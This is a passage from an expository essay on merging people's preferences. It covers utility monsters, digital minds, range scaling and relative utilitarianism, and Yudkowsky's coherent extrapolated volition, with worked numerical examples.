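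Parfit and Chappell were writing about how well a life goes. If utilities instead come from choices between gambles, we can't describe a utility monster until we choose a common scale. If we halve Mo's utilities, Mo gets four bags and Ann and Ben get one each. If we divide Mo's utilities by ten, Mo gets nothing. Range scaling would give each person two bags. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, likewise note that a preference of superhuman strength makes no sense without some extra structure for comparing agents.

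If a utility monster appears on the scale we have chosen, that may be a reason to choose another scale. But if we had good independent grounds for the scale, such as a reliable measure of how strongly beings want things, changing it just to remove the monster would mean ignoring a real claim. We would then have to accept the result or give up the sum rule.

### Minds that people could copy

Shulman and Bostrom argue that conscious software could turn Nozick's example into a practical problem. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds might run thousands of times faster than human ones, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. They might enjoy intense pleasure without getting bored, and would not need housing or medicine.

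Digital minds might also need very few resources to stay alive. In one of the paper's examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life, so the digital minds would have the stronger claim to the energy even if we counted a digital month as only a hundredth of a human one.

Other digital minds might want very little. Shulman and Bostrom mention a mind that wants someone to press a red button at least once. Including such a mind on our list of people would take almost nothing from anyone else. It becomes a problem only if creating satisfied minds counts in our favor, since we could then fill the world with them.

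A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates one mind that outweighs us with many minds that outweigh us collectively. The difference matters because a single monster may disappear when we change the scale, but a trillion copies with ordinary human preferences would outweigh us on any scale that treats them and us alike, and they would also win every vote. Parfit thought a huge population was a utility monster we could easily imagine.

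Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Under this rule, Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would share one vote. This removes the motive for copying, but it becomes harder to defend once the copies have lived separate lives and want different things. Counting only people who were alive before some date is also hard to defend, because it leaves out later minds that may matter as much as we do. They warn that favouring humans over comparable digital minds might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

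Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. If total well-being rises in proportion to what the digital minds get, this is about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might consider it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because advanced technology would make even their small share enormous. The sum rule would still rank the compromise slightly below leaving humans with nothing, so choosing it requires some other reason. They offer several, including uncertainty about which moral view is right. They think such an arrangement would be harder to maintain than to describe.

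### Small gains for many people

Majority rule protects Ann and Ben from Mo, since they can vote for three bags of rice each. But that vote leaves Mo with nothing, however much Mo needs the rice.

Suppose a town of 100 people votes on whether to flood a valley to make a boating lake. Fifty-one people would enjoy the lake a little and gain 1 unit of utility each. The other 49 live in the valley and would lose 100 each. The lake wins the vote, although the residents would lose 4,900 in total and the others would gain only 51. The sum rule rejects the lake as long as each resident loses more than about 1.04 times what each supporter gains, so we don't need an exact scale for comparing their utilities.

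The protection weakens as the minority gets smaller. If only one person lived in the valley and the town had 102 people, the supporters would gain 101 in total and the resident would lose 100, so the sum rule would favour the lake. In a world of eight billion, the rule would allow about 79 million people to lose 100 each if everyone else gained 1. Range scaling makes large losses count for even less, because it limits how much a victim's loss can count as well as a monster's gain.

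Defenders of the sum rule can reply that we take such risks ourselves. If none of the 102 people knew who lived in the valley, each would have a 1 in 102 chance of losing 100 and would otherwise gain 1. All of them would accept that gamble, as would Harsanyi's impartial observer. But the resident was never offered it and already knows who will lose. Extrapolation doesn't change this, since it gives people more knowledge and would not make the resident forget where they live. Whether the gamble should settle the matter depends on whether the resident still has a valid complaint despite the others' gains. I think the resident does, at least when the gains are this small.

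Yudkowsky's response to this danger, even from an extrapolated majority, was to make a shared wish easier to block than to establish.

### Wanting things for other people

So far, everyone has cared only about what happens to themselves. Suppose instead that ten people would each gain 1 from seeing Ben suffer, and Ben would lose 8. Making him suffer then gives a higher total than leaving him alone.

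In 1977, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to avoid this, which the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy describes in its entry *Preference*. He distinguished personal preferences, about what we ourselves do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that only personal preferences should count, because counting external ones would be "double counting". For example, my wish to be rich would count, but my wish that you be poor would not.

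Benevolent preferences also cause problems for summing utilities. Suppose the only dose of a medicine is worth 10 to Ann and 15 to Ben. Ann has four relatives who each gain 2 if she gets it, and Ben has no family. The total is 18 if Ann gets the dose and 15 if Ben does, so Ann gets it because her relatives' gains are added to hers. One objection is that Ben's claim to medicine should not depend on how popular he is. This is a better objection than "double counting", which is not quite accurate because each relative's utility function enters the sum only once.

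External preferences can also work against generous people. If Ann values a pound for Ben half as much as a pound for herself, and Ben cares only about himself, total utility rises by 1 when Ann gets a pound and by 1.5 when Ben does. The sum rule therefore gives every pound to Ben. Ann's generosity makes him a small utility monster, although she arguably gets part of what she wants.

In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Winger, a lawyer, objected to Dworkin that arguments for welfare programmes or charity must also depend on external preferences. The objection goes too far for most welfare programmes, because hungry people have a personal preference for food, but it is a serious problem for extrapolated preferences. If we counted only the preferences of existing humans and ignored their external preferences, animals and future people would not count at all. Nor would a parent's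 wish for her children to do well after her death.

Dworkin's critics also doubted that anyone could clearly separate the two kinds of preference. Someone who wants to be the richest person in town wants something for himself, but he can get it by making his neighbours poorer.

### Leaving out only malice

In 1977, Harsanyi proposed excluding only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarianism is based on goodwill towards other people, so the hostile part of someone's personality should not count, though the rest of their preferences would. This would protect Ben from the ten spectators while still counting what parents want for their children.

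Ignoring malicious preferences conflicts with the Pareto condition, though. Suppose a feud lowers Ann's and Ben's utility by 5 each, but each gains 8 from seeing the other suffer. Both gain 3 overall, so both prefer the feud to peace. If we ignore their malice, each loses 5, so the merged ranking puts peace above the feud. Many people would welcome this, but it means overruling a unanimous preference.

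Excluding malicious preferences requires a moral standard that does not come from the preferences themselves. Sadism is an easy case, but it is harder to say whether we should exclude a victim's wish to see her attacker punished, or a worker's resentment of an employer who cheated him. Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers also exclude "unreasonable" preferences, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Each exclusion makes the result depend more on what we think people ought to want.

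Extrapolation might remove some hateful preferences without an outside standard. Hatred often rests on false beliefs about the people one hates, and more knowledge would correct those beliefs. Yudkowsky's Fred would drop his plan to kill Steve because he disapproves of killing out of hatred. But someone else might know all the facts, understand his own motives and still be glad that his enemies suffer. The definition of extrapolated preferences doesn't rule this out. We could add "and be kinder" to the list of improvements, but that would bring back the outside standard.

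I expect extrapolation to remove much of people's malice, but nobody has evidence that it would remove all of it, and under the sum rule a little may be enough to outweigh a victim's suffering. If a million people each gained 0.001 units of utility from one person's agony, their total gain of 1,000 would outweigh any smaller loss to that person.

### Extra weight for the worse off

Instead of excluding preferences, we could change how we add them. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it is. One way to do this is to add the square roots of people's utilities, so that a rise from 0 to 10 counts for more than a rise from 70 to 81. Leximin goes further and gives complete priority to the worst off. If everyone starts at 0, the rules divide the rice like this:

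| Rule | What we must be able to compare | Ann | Ben | Mo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Gains and losses | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum of square roots | Levels, measured from a meaningful zero | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Leximin | Levels | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Summing the square roots of utilities gives a sensible compromise, but it requires the most information. If we add 1,000 to everyone's utilities, all comparisons of levels and of gains stay the same, yet Mo gets all six bags again, because the square roots of such large numbers rise almost in a straight line over this range and the rule behaves almost like the sum rule. We therefore need a meaningful zero, such as a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A theory of well-being might supply such a zero, but choices between gambles do not.

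Leximin doesn't require a meaningful zero, but it does require comparing who is worse off. If we again subtract 100 from Mo's utilities alone, Mo is the worst off even after getting all the rice, so leximin also gives Mo everything. It would do so even if each bag helped Mo only a little. Chappell notes that priority for the worse off can create its own monsters, and would require us to impose great harms on everyone else to relieve such a monster even slightly. He thinks Nozick's case appeals mainly because we dislike taking from people to benefit someone who is already well off. This would explain why giving resources to NUM seems so much more acceptable.

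But some people also want to spread benefits widely. In another of Chappell's cases, NUM is at −220 and nine other people are at −200. There are ten resources, each of which can relieve 2 points of NUM's suffering or 1 point of someone else's. If NUM gets all ten, everybody ends up at −200, which is best under both the sum rule and leximin. Giving each person one resource would leave NUM at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell argues against this equal split because equal treatment is not fair when people's needs differ.

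Giving priority to the worse off is different from preferring equality. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, a post on LessWrong, objects that putting equality before everything else could favour harming everyone, as long as the best off lost slightly more. Lowering Ann's utility from 100 to 90 and Ben's from 10 to 5 narrows the gap from 90 to 85. Under leximin, this change would be worse because Ben, the worst off, loses utility.

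### Rights as limits

Nozick's own answer was to treat rights as "side-constraints", which forbid violating a person's rights whatever good would come of it, as Pomona College's course notes *Nozick on Rights* explain. If the residents have a right to their valley, nobody may flood it for a lake, however many people would enjoy the boating. Applying this rule requires no comparison of utilities.

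We would still have to decide which rights people have, and people might not agree about them even after reflecting for longer. It is also hard to treat rights as absolute. Nozick asked whether we may cause one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering, and suggested that the constraint against harming the person might relax in such cases. We would then have to compare the discomfort with the suffering, so we would still need interpersonal comparisons.

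Rights can also conflict with what everyone wants, as Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Prue thinks a book is indecent. She would most like nobody to read it, but she would rather read it herself than let Lou enjoy it. Lou would most like Prue to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Suppose each of them has a right to decide what they read. Prue's right puts "nobody reads it" above "Prue reads it", and Lou's right puts "Lou reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both of them prefer Prue reading it to Lou reading it, so the Pareto condition puts "Prue reads it" above "Lou reads it", which completes a cycle. Dworkin's exclusion would break the cycle by ignoring what each of them wants the other to read, but we would then have to give up the Pareto condition for people's full preferences, as we did with the feud.

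Rights of this kind protect what people already have but give little guidance about resources that nobody owns yet. Mo may not take the six bags of rice if they belong to Ann and Ben, but if the three of them find the rice on a beach, we still need a rule for dividing it. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about digital minds, which could have stronger claims than humans to public aid and natural resources without violating anybody's rights.

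## 1951 to 2026: Giving everyone the same range

Range scaling gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives and measures each person's utilities against the distance between that person's best and worst outcomes. If u is the person's utility function, the scaled utility of an outcome x is

v(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

Economists call the rule of adding up these scaled utilities relative utilitarianism. It gives the same result whatever unit and zero point we start from. In the example with three people and three outcomes, B wins with a total of 2.5, against 2.0 for A and 1.0 for C.

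Because the scaled numbers come from choices between gambles, moving from A to B is as bad for Persons 1 and 2 as each losing 20 percentage points from their chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. For Person 3, it is as good as gaining 90 points. The rule ranks B above A because the 90-point gain is larger than the combined 40-point loss. It compares people by counting a percentage point as worth the same to everyone.

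Aziz mentions two reasons for accepting this. It gives people an equal say, much as each voter has one vote. We may also care more about what share of their own maximum utility people get than about how much utility they get.

### An outcome nobody would choose

Kenneth Arrow rejected range scaling in 1951, in the same book as his impossibility theorem. Gonczarowski and Segev recount in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2026) that he called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding or removing outcomes that nobody would choose can change its result.

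To see the problem, add an outcome D to the example. On the original scale from 0 to 10, Persons 1 and 2 value D at 0 and Person 3 values it at −20. Person 3's utilities now run from −20 to 10, so we add 20 to each of them and divide by 30:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.67 | 2.57 | 1.00 | 0 |

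A now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, and all three people prefer both A and B to D. D makes Person 3's range three times as long, which cuts Person 3's weight to a third. B beats A only if that weight is above 4/9.

If people could add outcomes to the list, Persons 1 and 2 would have a motive to add something that Person 3 dreads, and Person 3 could respond by adding something that Persons 1 and 2 dread. For example, if we replace D with an outcome that Persons 1 and 2 value at −200 and Person 3 at 0, the totals become 2.00 for A, 2.88 for B and 2.90 for C, so C wins. Nobody has to exaggerate their scores to do this, so reading people's preferences correctly would not prevent it.

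### Conditions that single out the rule

Economists did not find conditions that lead to range scaling until the 1990s. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions, applied them to preferences between gambles, and proved that range scaling is the only rule that meets them all. Their main change was to let the merged ranking respond to how strong people's preferences are. They also quote an argument that violating independence is unavoidable if comparisons between people have to come from people's own preferences.

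*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example that makes this change look reasonable. One person values outcomes f and g at 1 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 1. Both value a third outcome, h, at α. Under independence, the merged ranking must be the same for every α strictly between 0 and 1, although h looks like a terrible compromise at 0.01 and an excellent one at 0.99. Under range scaling, f and g each total 1 and h totals 2α, so h ranks first when α is above one half.

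Dhillon and Mertens replaced independence with a weaker condition about redundant outcomes. An outcome is redundant if some gamble over the other outcomes is exactly as good for everyone. Suppose we add an outcome M to A, B and C, and all three people consider M as good as a coin flip between A and C. If they all later consider M as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, the merged ranking of A, B and C must stay the same. No gamble over A, B and C is as bad for Person 3 as D, so D is not redundant and the condition allows it to change the result.

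Other economists reached range scaling from different starting points. In 1998 Edi Karni considered an observer who can give different people different gambles. According to Karni and Weymark's *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024), he assumed that people are equally well off if they have the same chance of their own best outcome and otherwise get their own worst. Giving Ann a 70% chance of her best outcome and Ben a 40% chance of his is then as good as the reverse. In 2000 Uzi Segal considered how to divide a stock of goods when one option is to give nobody anything, which provides a natural worst outcome.

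Karni and Weymark also showed that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which leaves people's weights open, needs only a small addition to make the weights equal. Suppose a change raises Ann's utility by 0.3 on her scale from 0 to 1, lowers Ben's by 0.3 on his, and doesn't affect anyone else's. Their impartiality condition requires the merged ranking to treat the situations before and after the change as equally good. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ranking follows a weighted sum, so 0.3 times Ann's weight must equal 0.3 times Ben's, which means their weights are equal. The same argument works for any two people, as long as each person has a preference between some pair of gambles that everyone else is indifferent between.

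This condition has range scaling built into it, as Karni and Weymark acknowledge. They call their way of measuring strength of preference a normative judgement, one that treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. Suppose the only options are to treat Ann, who will die without treatment, or Ben, who has a headache. If each cares only about their own treatment, getting it raises either person's utility from 0 to 1, so treating Ben's headache counts as just as good as saving Ann's life.

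Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive equal weights without starting from equal strengths. They look at the exchange rate between two people in the merged ranking. If Ann gets a slightly higher chance of her best outcome instead of her worst, how much of the same chance must Ben lose for the ranking to be indifferent? Three conditions imply that this rate is always 1:

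- The rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- The rate doesn't change when people change their minds only about redundant outcomes.
- The rule treats people alike.

The condition that only the two people's preferences matter prevents the rule from giving people extra weight for having unusual preferences, which one might want to do to protect minorities. The condition about redundant outcomes prevents it from giving less weight to people with bad taste. Börgers and Choo present these conditions as a description of choices a planner might make, not as requirements planners ought to follow, and show that a planner who makes such choices must be using range scaling. Their proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people, and it leaves out some combinations of preferences.

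Börgers and Choo also found errors in a separate derivation that Dhillon published alone in 1998. They gave a counterexample to one of its results and did not know whether anyone could repair the main theorem. Karni and Weymark still called this an open question in 2024. The 1999 theorem by Dhillon and Mertens still holds, although Börgers and Choo point out that an example in that paper contradicts a side remark about one of its conditions.

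### What replaces independence

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, stay closer to Arrow. They require the merged ranking to obey the expected utility axioms, satisfy strong Pareto, and treat people alike. They then separate two restrictions that Arrow had combined, both of which concern the menu, meaning the outcomes we can actually choose. Their independence condition forbids using people's preferences about outcomes that are not on the menu. Menu independence requires the merged ranking of two outcomes to stay the same when we remove other outcomes from the menu.

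No rule meets all five conditions, and Peitler and Schlag think the two restrictions are less compelling than the other three conditions. They argue against menu independence with Sen's example of a polite guest who might take an apple if two are left in the basket but not if only one is.

They weaken the restrictions using the idea of a comparable outcome. An outcome is comparable to a set of others if each person has some gamble over that set that is exactly as good for them. The gamble may differ from person to person, so an outcome is comparable whenever it lies within everyone's existing range. For example, B is comparable to A and C because it is as good as an 80% chance of A for Persons 1 and 2 and as good as a 10% chance of A for Person 3. B is not redundant, since no single gamble matches it for all three. D is not comparable to A, B and C because it is worse for Person 3 than any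 gamble over them.

Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems with this idea:

- Keep independence, but require the merged ranking to stay the same only when the outcomes we remove from the menu are comparable to those that remain. The only possible rule is then range scaling over the menu.
- Keep menu independence, but forbid the use of preferences about outcomes outside the menu only when those outcomes are comparable to the rest. The only possible rule is then range scaling over all possible outcomes, whether or not we can choose them.

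Their proof shows where the equal weights come from. It uses three outcomes, each of which is best for one person and worst for the other two. Suppose the merged ranking puts Person 1's favourite above Person 2's. If those two people swap preferences, the ranking must stay the same, because the rule treats people alike. But the two outcomes have also traded places in people's preferences, and Peitler and Schlag derive from their conditions that the names of the outcomes make no difference here, so the ranking should reverse. The outcomes must therefore tie, and by Harsanyi's theorem this is possible only if the three people's scaled utilities have equal weights.

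Each of the three imaginary outcomes gives everyone either a 0 or a 1, which is within everyone's existing range, so adding them to A, B and C doesn't affect the ranking of the original three. The weights in the original example must therefore be equal too.

The theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes for n people. For everyone alive today, this is about 16 billion outcomes, far fewer than the number of possible futures. Unlike the 1999 theorem, Peitler and Schlag's result also covers people whose preferences are exactly opposed or, like those of Persons 1 and 2, identical.

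### Students and adults

Peitler and Schlag apply scaling over all possible outcomes to a firm with no production costs that sells to students and adults. If the firm may charge different prices, it charges students $20 and adults $35. If it must charge one price, it charges everyone $30. Economists usually measure the gain to buyers by consumer surplus, which is how much more they would have been willing to pay than they did pay. To scale each group's gain, we divide it by the gain from getting the product free:

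| | Students | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus with two prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
| Surplus with one price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |
| Scaled utility with two prices | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Scaled utility with one price | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The scaled figures are utilities per person, and the last column assumes equal numbers of students and adults. The total in dollars favours one price, while range scaling favours two prices. If students made up less than about 29% of buyers, range scaling would also favour one price.

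The total in dollars would be a good guide if the adults paid the students to accept the single price. Peitler and Schlag calculate that a payment between $7,500 and $18,750 would leave both groups better off than with two prices. But such payments rarely happen, and without them, adding dollars gives more influence to people who can pay more. Range scaling avoids this by assuming that getting the product free would matter as much to a student as to an adult.

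### The children and the toys

An example from Pearce shows how much can depend on outcomes other than the options being compared. He imagines choosing between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and the fifth prefers y. With only this information, he would choose x. He then learns that the first four children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness, and will die a long, terrifying death under x but recover under y. He now wants y, although no child's ranking of the two has changed.

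Range scaling over the menu gets this case wrong. With only two outcomes, everyone who prefers one to the other has a utility of 1 for the one they prefer and 0 for the other, so adding scaled utilities is the same as counting votes, and x wins by four to one. Likewise, if flooding the valley were the only question on the list, the 51 people who wanted a boating lake would get it at the expense of the 49 who lived in the valley.

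Peitler and Schlag add four outcomes that we can imagine but not choose. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. Suppose one extra toy is worth a thousandth of the difference in utility between a child's own death and having 1,001 toys. The first four children then value x at 1 and y at 0.999, and the fifth values x at 0 and y at about 1. The total is 4 for x and almost 5 for y, so y ranks higher.

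Pearce's complaint goes further than independence, which rules out nothing if there are only two outcomes. He wants to know what each outcome would be like for each child, and uses preferences as evidence about that. In another version of his example, he learns only that the first four children said they guessed x would be better and asked to go back to playing, while the fifth said x would cause her a personal crisis from which she would probably never recover. This would also make him doubt x, even though nobody had described any other outcomes.

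Range scaling can use this kind of evidence only through people's preferences about the outcomes on the list. Suppose that saving the fifth child would cost the other four all their toys. If having no toys is the worst outcome on the list for those four, letting the fifth child die gets a total of 4 and saving her gets 1. If the list also contains each child's own death, and losing their toys would lower each of the four healthy children by only a twentieth of their range, saving her gets 4.8, while letting her die still gets 4.

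### Scaling by efficient outcomes

In Pearce's example, we want the rule to take account of outcomes that are not available. In Arrow's, we want it to ignore an outcome that nobody would choose. Gonczarowski and Segev, who first posted their proposal in 2024, address Arrow's objection by leaving inefficient outcomes out of the scaling. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome or gamble is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. They give each person 1 for their best efficient outcome and 0 for their worst efficient outcome, and then average:

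V(x) = (1/n) × the sum over all n people of (u(x) − lowest efficient u) / (highest efficient u − lowest efficient u)

In the example, D is inefficient because everyone prefers B to it. Person 3's scale therefore runs from A to C again, and B wins with an average of 0.83, against 0.67 for A and 0.33 for C. D still gets a score (−2 for Person 3), but it no longer affects anyone's unit.

Gonczarowski and Segev also use the method to measure how much worse an outcome is than the best one. Here A falls short of B by about 0.17 per person. They prove that this is the only measure, apart from the choice of a global unit, that meets six conditions:

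- An outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody has a smaller shortfall.
- The measure treats people alike.
- The shortfall of a gamble is the average of the shortfalls of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- Removing outcomes doesn't change the differences between the remaining shortfalls, as long as everyone's best outcome and worst efficient outcome stay equally good for them.
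- Combining several separate copies of the same situation doesn't change those differences.
- In every situation, some outcome has a shortfall of zero.

If we replace "worst efficient outcome" with "worst outcome" in the condition about removing outcomes, a similar argument leads to ordinary range scaling. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether we think a dominated outcome can show how much people have at stake.

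In Pearce's example, suppose that in the imagined outcomes where one of the first four children dies, the survivors get 1,000 toys instead of 1,001. Everyone is then at least as well off under y, and the child who would have died is much better off, so these outcomes are inefficient. The only efficient outcomes are now x, y and gambles between them, so x wins by four to one and the fifth child dies. It seems absurd that her life should depend on whether children in imagined outcomes get one more toy. Ordinary range scaling would save her in both versions because the other children's ranges would still include dying.

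Leaving out inefficient outcomes also fails to stop some terrible outcomes from affecting people's weights. Suppose a Person 4 hates Person 3, likes D best, and is indifferent between A, B and C. D is now efficient because no other outcome is as good for Person 4. Person 3's range stretches down to D again, and the totals are 2.67 for A, 2.57 for B, 1 for C and 1 for D. A wins, so a single enemy has reduced Person 3's influence over the choice between A, B and C, even though the enemy is indifferent between them.

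An outcome that is very good for one person can have the same effect. If we leave out D and Person 4 and add an efficient outcome that Person 3 values at 30 and the others value at 0, A still gets 2.0, but B drops to 1.9 and the new outcome gets only 1. Person 3 loses the compromise because something much better for them is possible, even though the rule does not select it.

### A limit on gains and losses

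Ordinary range scaling keeps everyone's utility between 0 and 1, so a utility monster can add at most 1 to the total, but no victim can lose more than 1 either.

Suppose that in a world of eight billion people, one person goes from their best future to their worst, which lowers the total by 1. If each of the others gains just over one eight-billionth of their own range, their gains add up to more than 1, so the change counts as an improvement under the rule. The result is the same whether the victim's worst future is a dull life or decades of torture. Without the limit, one person's loss could be large enough to outweigh a small gain for everyone else, but the limit caps that loss at 1.

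The limit can also work against someone who needs help. When Ann, Ben and Mo divided six bags of rice, range scaling gave each of them two. Now suppose the outcome set also includes an enormous harvest that would raise Mo's utility to 1,000 but wouldn't help Ann or Ben, who each want no more than three bags. On the original common scale, Mo gains 16 from a first bag, while Ann and Ben each gain 3 from a third. After rescaling, Mo's first bag counts for only 16/1,000, or 0.016, while a third bag for Ann or Ben counts for 3/19, or about 0.16. The rule now gives Ann and Ben three bags each and Mo none, because a harvest that does not exist has widened Mo's range.

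The opposite problem arises with people who care about very little. Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes has no range, and Peitler and Schlag give such a person 0 for everything. If that person develops a very faint preference, their best and worst outcomes are immediately a full point apart. More reflection could give many people faint preferences about matters they are now indifferent to. If a person had no other preferences, range scaling would stretch these to the same range as everyone else's.

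### Which futures to put on the list

Gonczarowski and Segev note that Dhillon and Mertens wanted the outcome set to include each person's best and worst outcomes within a "universal" set. On this view, D should have been on the list from the start. This answers the objection that the list keeps changing, but someone still has to say what the universal set contains.

With extrapolated preferences, the outcomes are whole futures, and the best and worst may be extreme. Suppose they run from immediate death to a billion good years of life, and a single dose of medicine would give one person a hundred good years. Ann thinks a hundred years is most of what she could want, and values it at 0.9. Ben values every year equally, so he values a hundred at one ten-millionth. Range scaling gives the dose to Ann, and would still do so if the dose gave Ben 800 million years. If there were no upper limit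 to the years Ben could have, he would have no best outcome, and range scaling would not work.

The same numbers would look reasonable if a billion years of life were available for Ann and Ben to share. Ann would get what she mostly wants, and Ben would get almost all the rest. The numbers look unreasonable in the medicine case because the rule measures a small choice against enormous futures that the choice doesn't include.

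Mistakes about extreme futures can also affect ordinary choices. If Person 3 values D at −10 instead of −20, the totals are 2.50 for A and 2.55 for B, so B wins again. So to choose between A and B, we need to know fairly precisely how bad D is for Person 3. Yudkowsky warned that extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes, and people's views of the strangest futures are probably the hardest to extrapolate. Range scaling makes each person's weight depend only on their best and worst outcomes, which are likely to be among those futures, whereas variance scaling uses every outcome on the list.

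If we listed only the futures that a machine can bring about, the list would grow with the machine's abilities, and people's weights would change with it. The machine might also face a long series of choices between two options, and scaling over each menu separately would amount to majority rule. The machine would choose A from A and B, but B from A, B and C. For government policy, Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling over all possible outcomes, partly for this reason, since policymakers often decide on one proposal at a time. They recommend scaling over the menu for bargaining, where they think a fair share should depend on what the parties can achieve together.

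They also warn that a planner who can tailor the list to each case could justify almost any choice. We could reduce this danger by fixing the list before anyone knows what people's extrapolated preferences are. But whoever drew it up would already have some idea of what different groups dread. Including a future that is an unbearable sacrilege to the members of one religion and harmless to everyone else would reduce those members' influence on every other question.

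## 2004 to 2025: Merging extrapolated volitions by coherence or by bargaining

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay proposes deciding by coherence, which grows as more people's extrapolated preferences actively favour something and shrinks as more actively oppose it. Coherence also grows when people support their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". Opposition counts for less when it is muddled, meaning that it contradicts itself. In his example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. Because the proposal counts how strongly people feel, it would give a religious group more say over a future that its members dread. It uses neither a list of outcomes nor a utility scale.

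### Strength without a scale

For 10% to counter 60%, each person in the smaller group must count at least six times as much as each person in the larger one. Choices between gambles could not determine this ratio of weights. Yudkowsky takes it from psychology instead, so his rule makes interpersonal comparisons, but he doesn't say how to measure them.

Both of his signs of strength can mislead. Suppose Ann calmly says she would rather not lose her house, while Ben shouts about a change to the rules of football. Ben has the stronger emotion. More knowledge might calm him, but people also differ in temperament, and none of the listed improvements would make everyone equally excitable. Settled conviction has a similar problem. Someone who has never taken an objection seriously may be more settled than someone who has weighed both sides for years and still feels torn, even if the second person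 has far more at stake.

Yudkowsky expected extrapolated wishes to conflict less than present ones, partly because people would correct factual errors and partly because of an asymmetry between love and hatred. He wrote that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who love everyone, add up like the photons in a laser. The hatred cancels if the hostile groups are about equal in size. If 90% of people hate the other 10%, it cancels only if each member of the minority counts for nine times as much as each member of the majority.

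### Stopping and steering

Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves have an 80% probability of attaching a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but he thinks it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The required agreement also depends on how much of the future is at stake. Steering into one of a hundred possible futures rules out the other 99, so it needs much broader support than ruling out a single future.

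The distinction depends on what would happen otherwise and on how we divide up the futures. Suppose most people want to end ageing and a minority strongly objects. The minority may be able to block the change if it counts as steering humanity into a particular new future, but the majority has the easier task if it counts as preventing billions of deaths. In his essay, Yudkowsky mentions ageing as a rule of nature he would like to change, but he doesn't say which description to use.

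Where people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the machine should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in the required sense. He would let the programmers try extrapolating further or reordering the steps, but not search through many definitions until one produced agreement.

### The extrapolated majority

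Yudkowsky asks why a machine should merge people's wishes, "and risk a tyranny of the extrapolated majority", when it could grant each person's wish separately. He replies that people can move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not back. If the programmers gave everyone a separate domain, they would have to define what counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other, and nobody could later correct their mistakes. Under a collective procedure, people could still choose separate domains, or decide to include chimpanzees.

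He also doubts that individual wishes are always enough. An infant's mind contains no plan to become an adult, so extrapolating it alone might produce a "super-infant" that no parent would recognize. He suspects that 95% of people would want to prevent this, and he asks whether we are sure we don't want a tyranny of that majority.

In Yudkowsky's harder case, 80% of humanity remains selfish after extrapolation. This majority might agree to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings, since the rule wouldn't harm its own members. It might also vote to exclude the other 20% from later decisions. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to rule it out with a list of rights, because he thinks choosing the list would amount to taking over the world. He also says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He thinks the extrapolated majority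 would probably adopt a bill of rights itself.

The main remaining safeguard is a Last Judge, one person who would look at the result and could only let it proceed or stop it. The judge couldn't choose humanity's future, but would have to rely on their own moral views to decide what is bad enough to stop.

Yudkowsky also reconsidered coherence in the essay. He came to distinguish rules for a pleasant future from the initial procedure for finding out what rules people want, and he decided that the rules about coherence and blocking were rules for a pleasant future. He worried that people could hardly ever remove a requirement to compromise if they had to compromise on removing it, so he thought a side that won strongly enough should be able to rewrite the initial procedure completely. This is reasonable if the programmers' first attempt is bad. But the selfish 80% also want to rewrite that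 procedure, and if they did, the 20% would lose the rule that makes it easier to say no just when they most needed it.

### A budget of influence

Arbital's later account suggests another way to count strength. It refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, originally a way to act when we are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, where they can give way on some questions to get more influence on others. If people's extrapolated preferences had delegates too, the vegans' delegates could use much of their influence to protect animals. Arbital argues that they should then win, because few other people would strongly want to hurt animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone.

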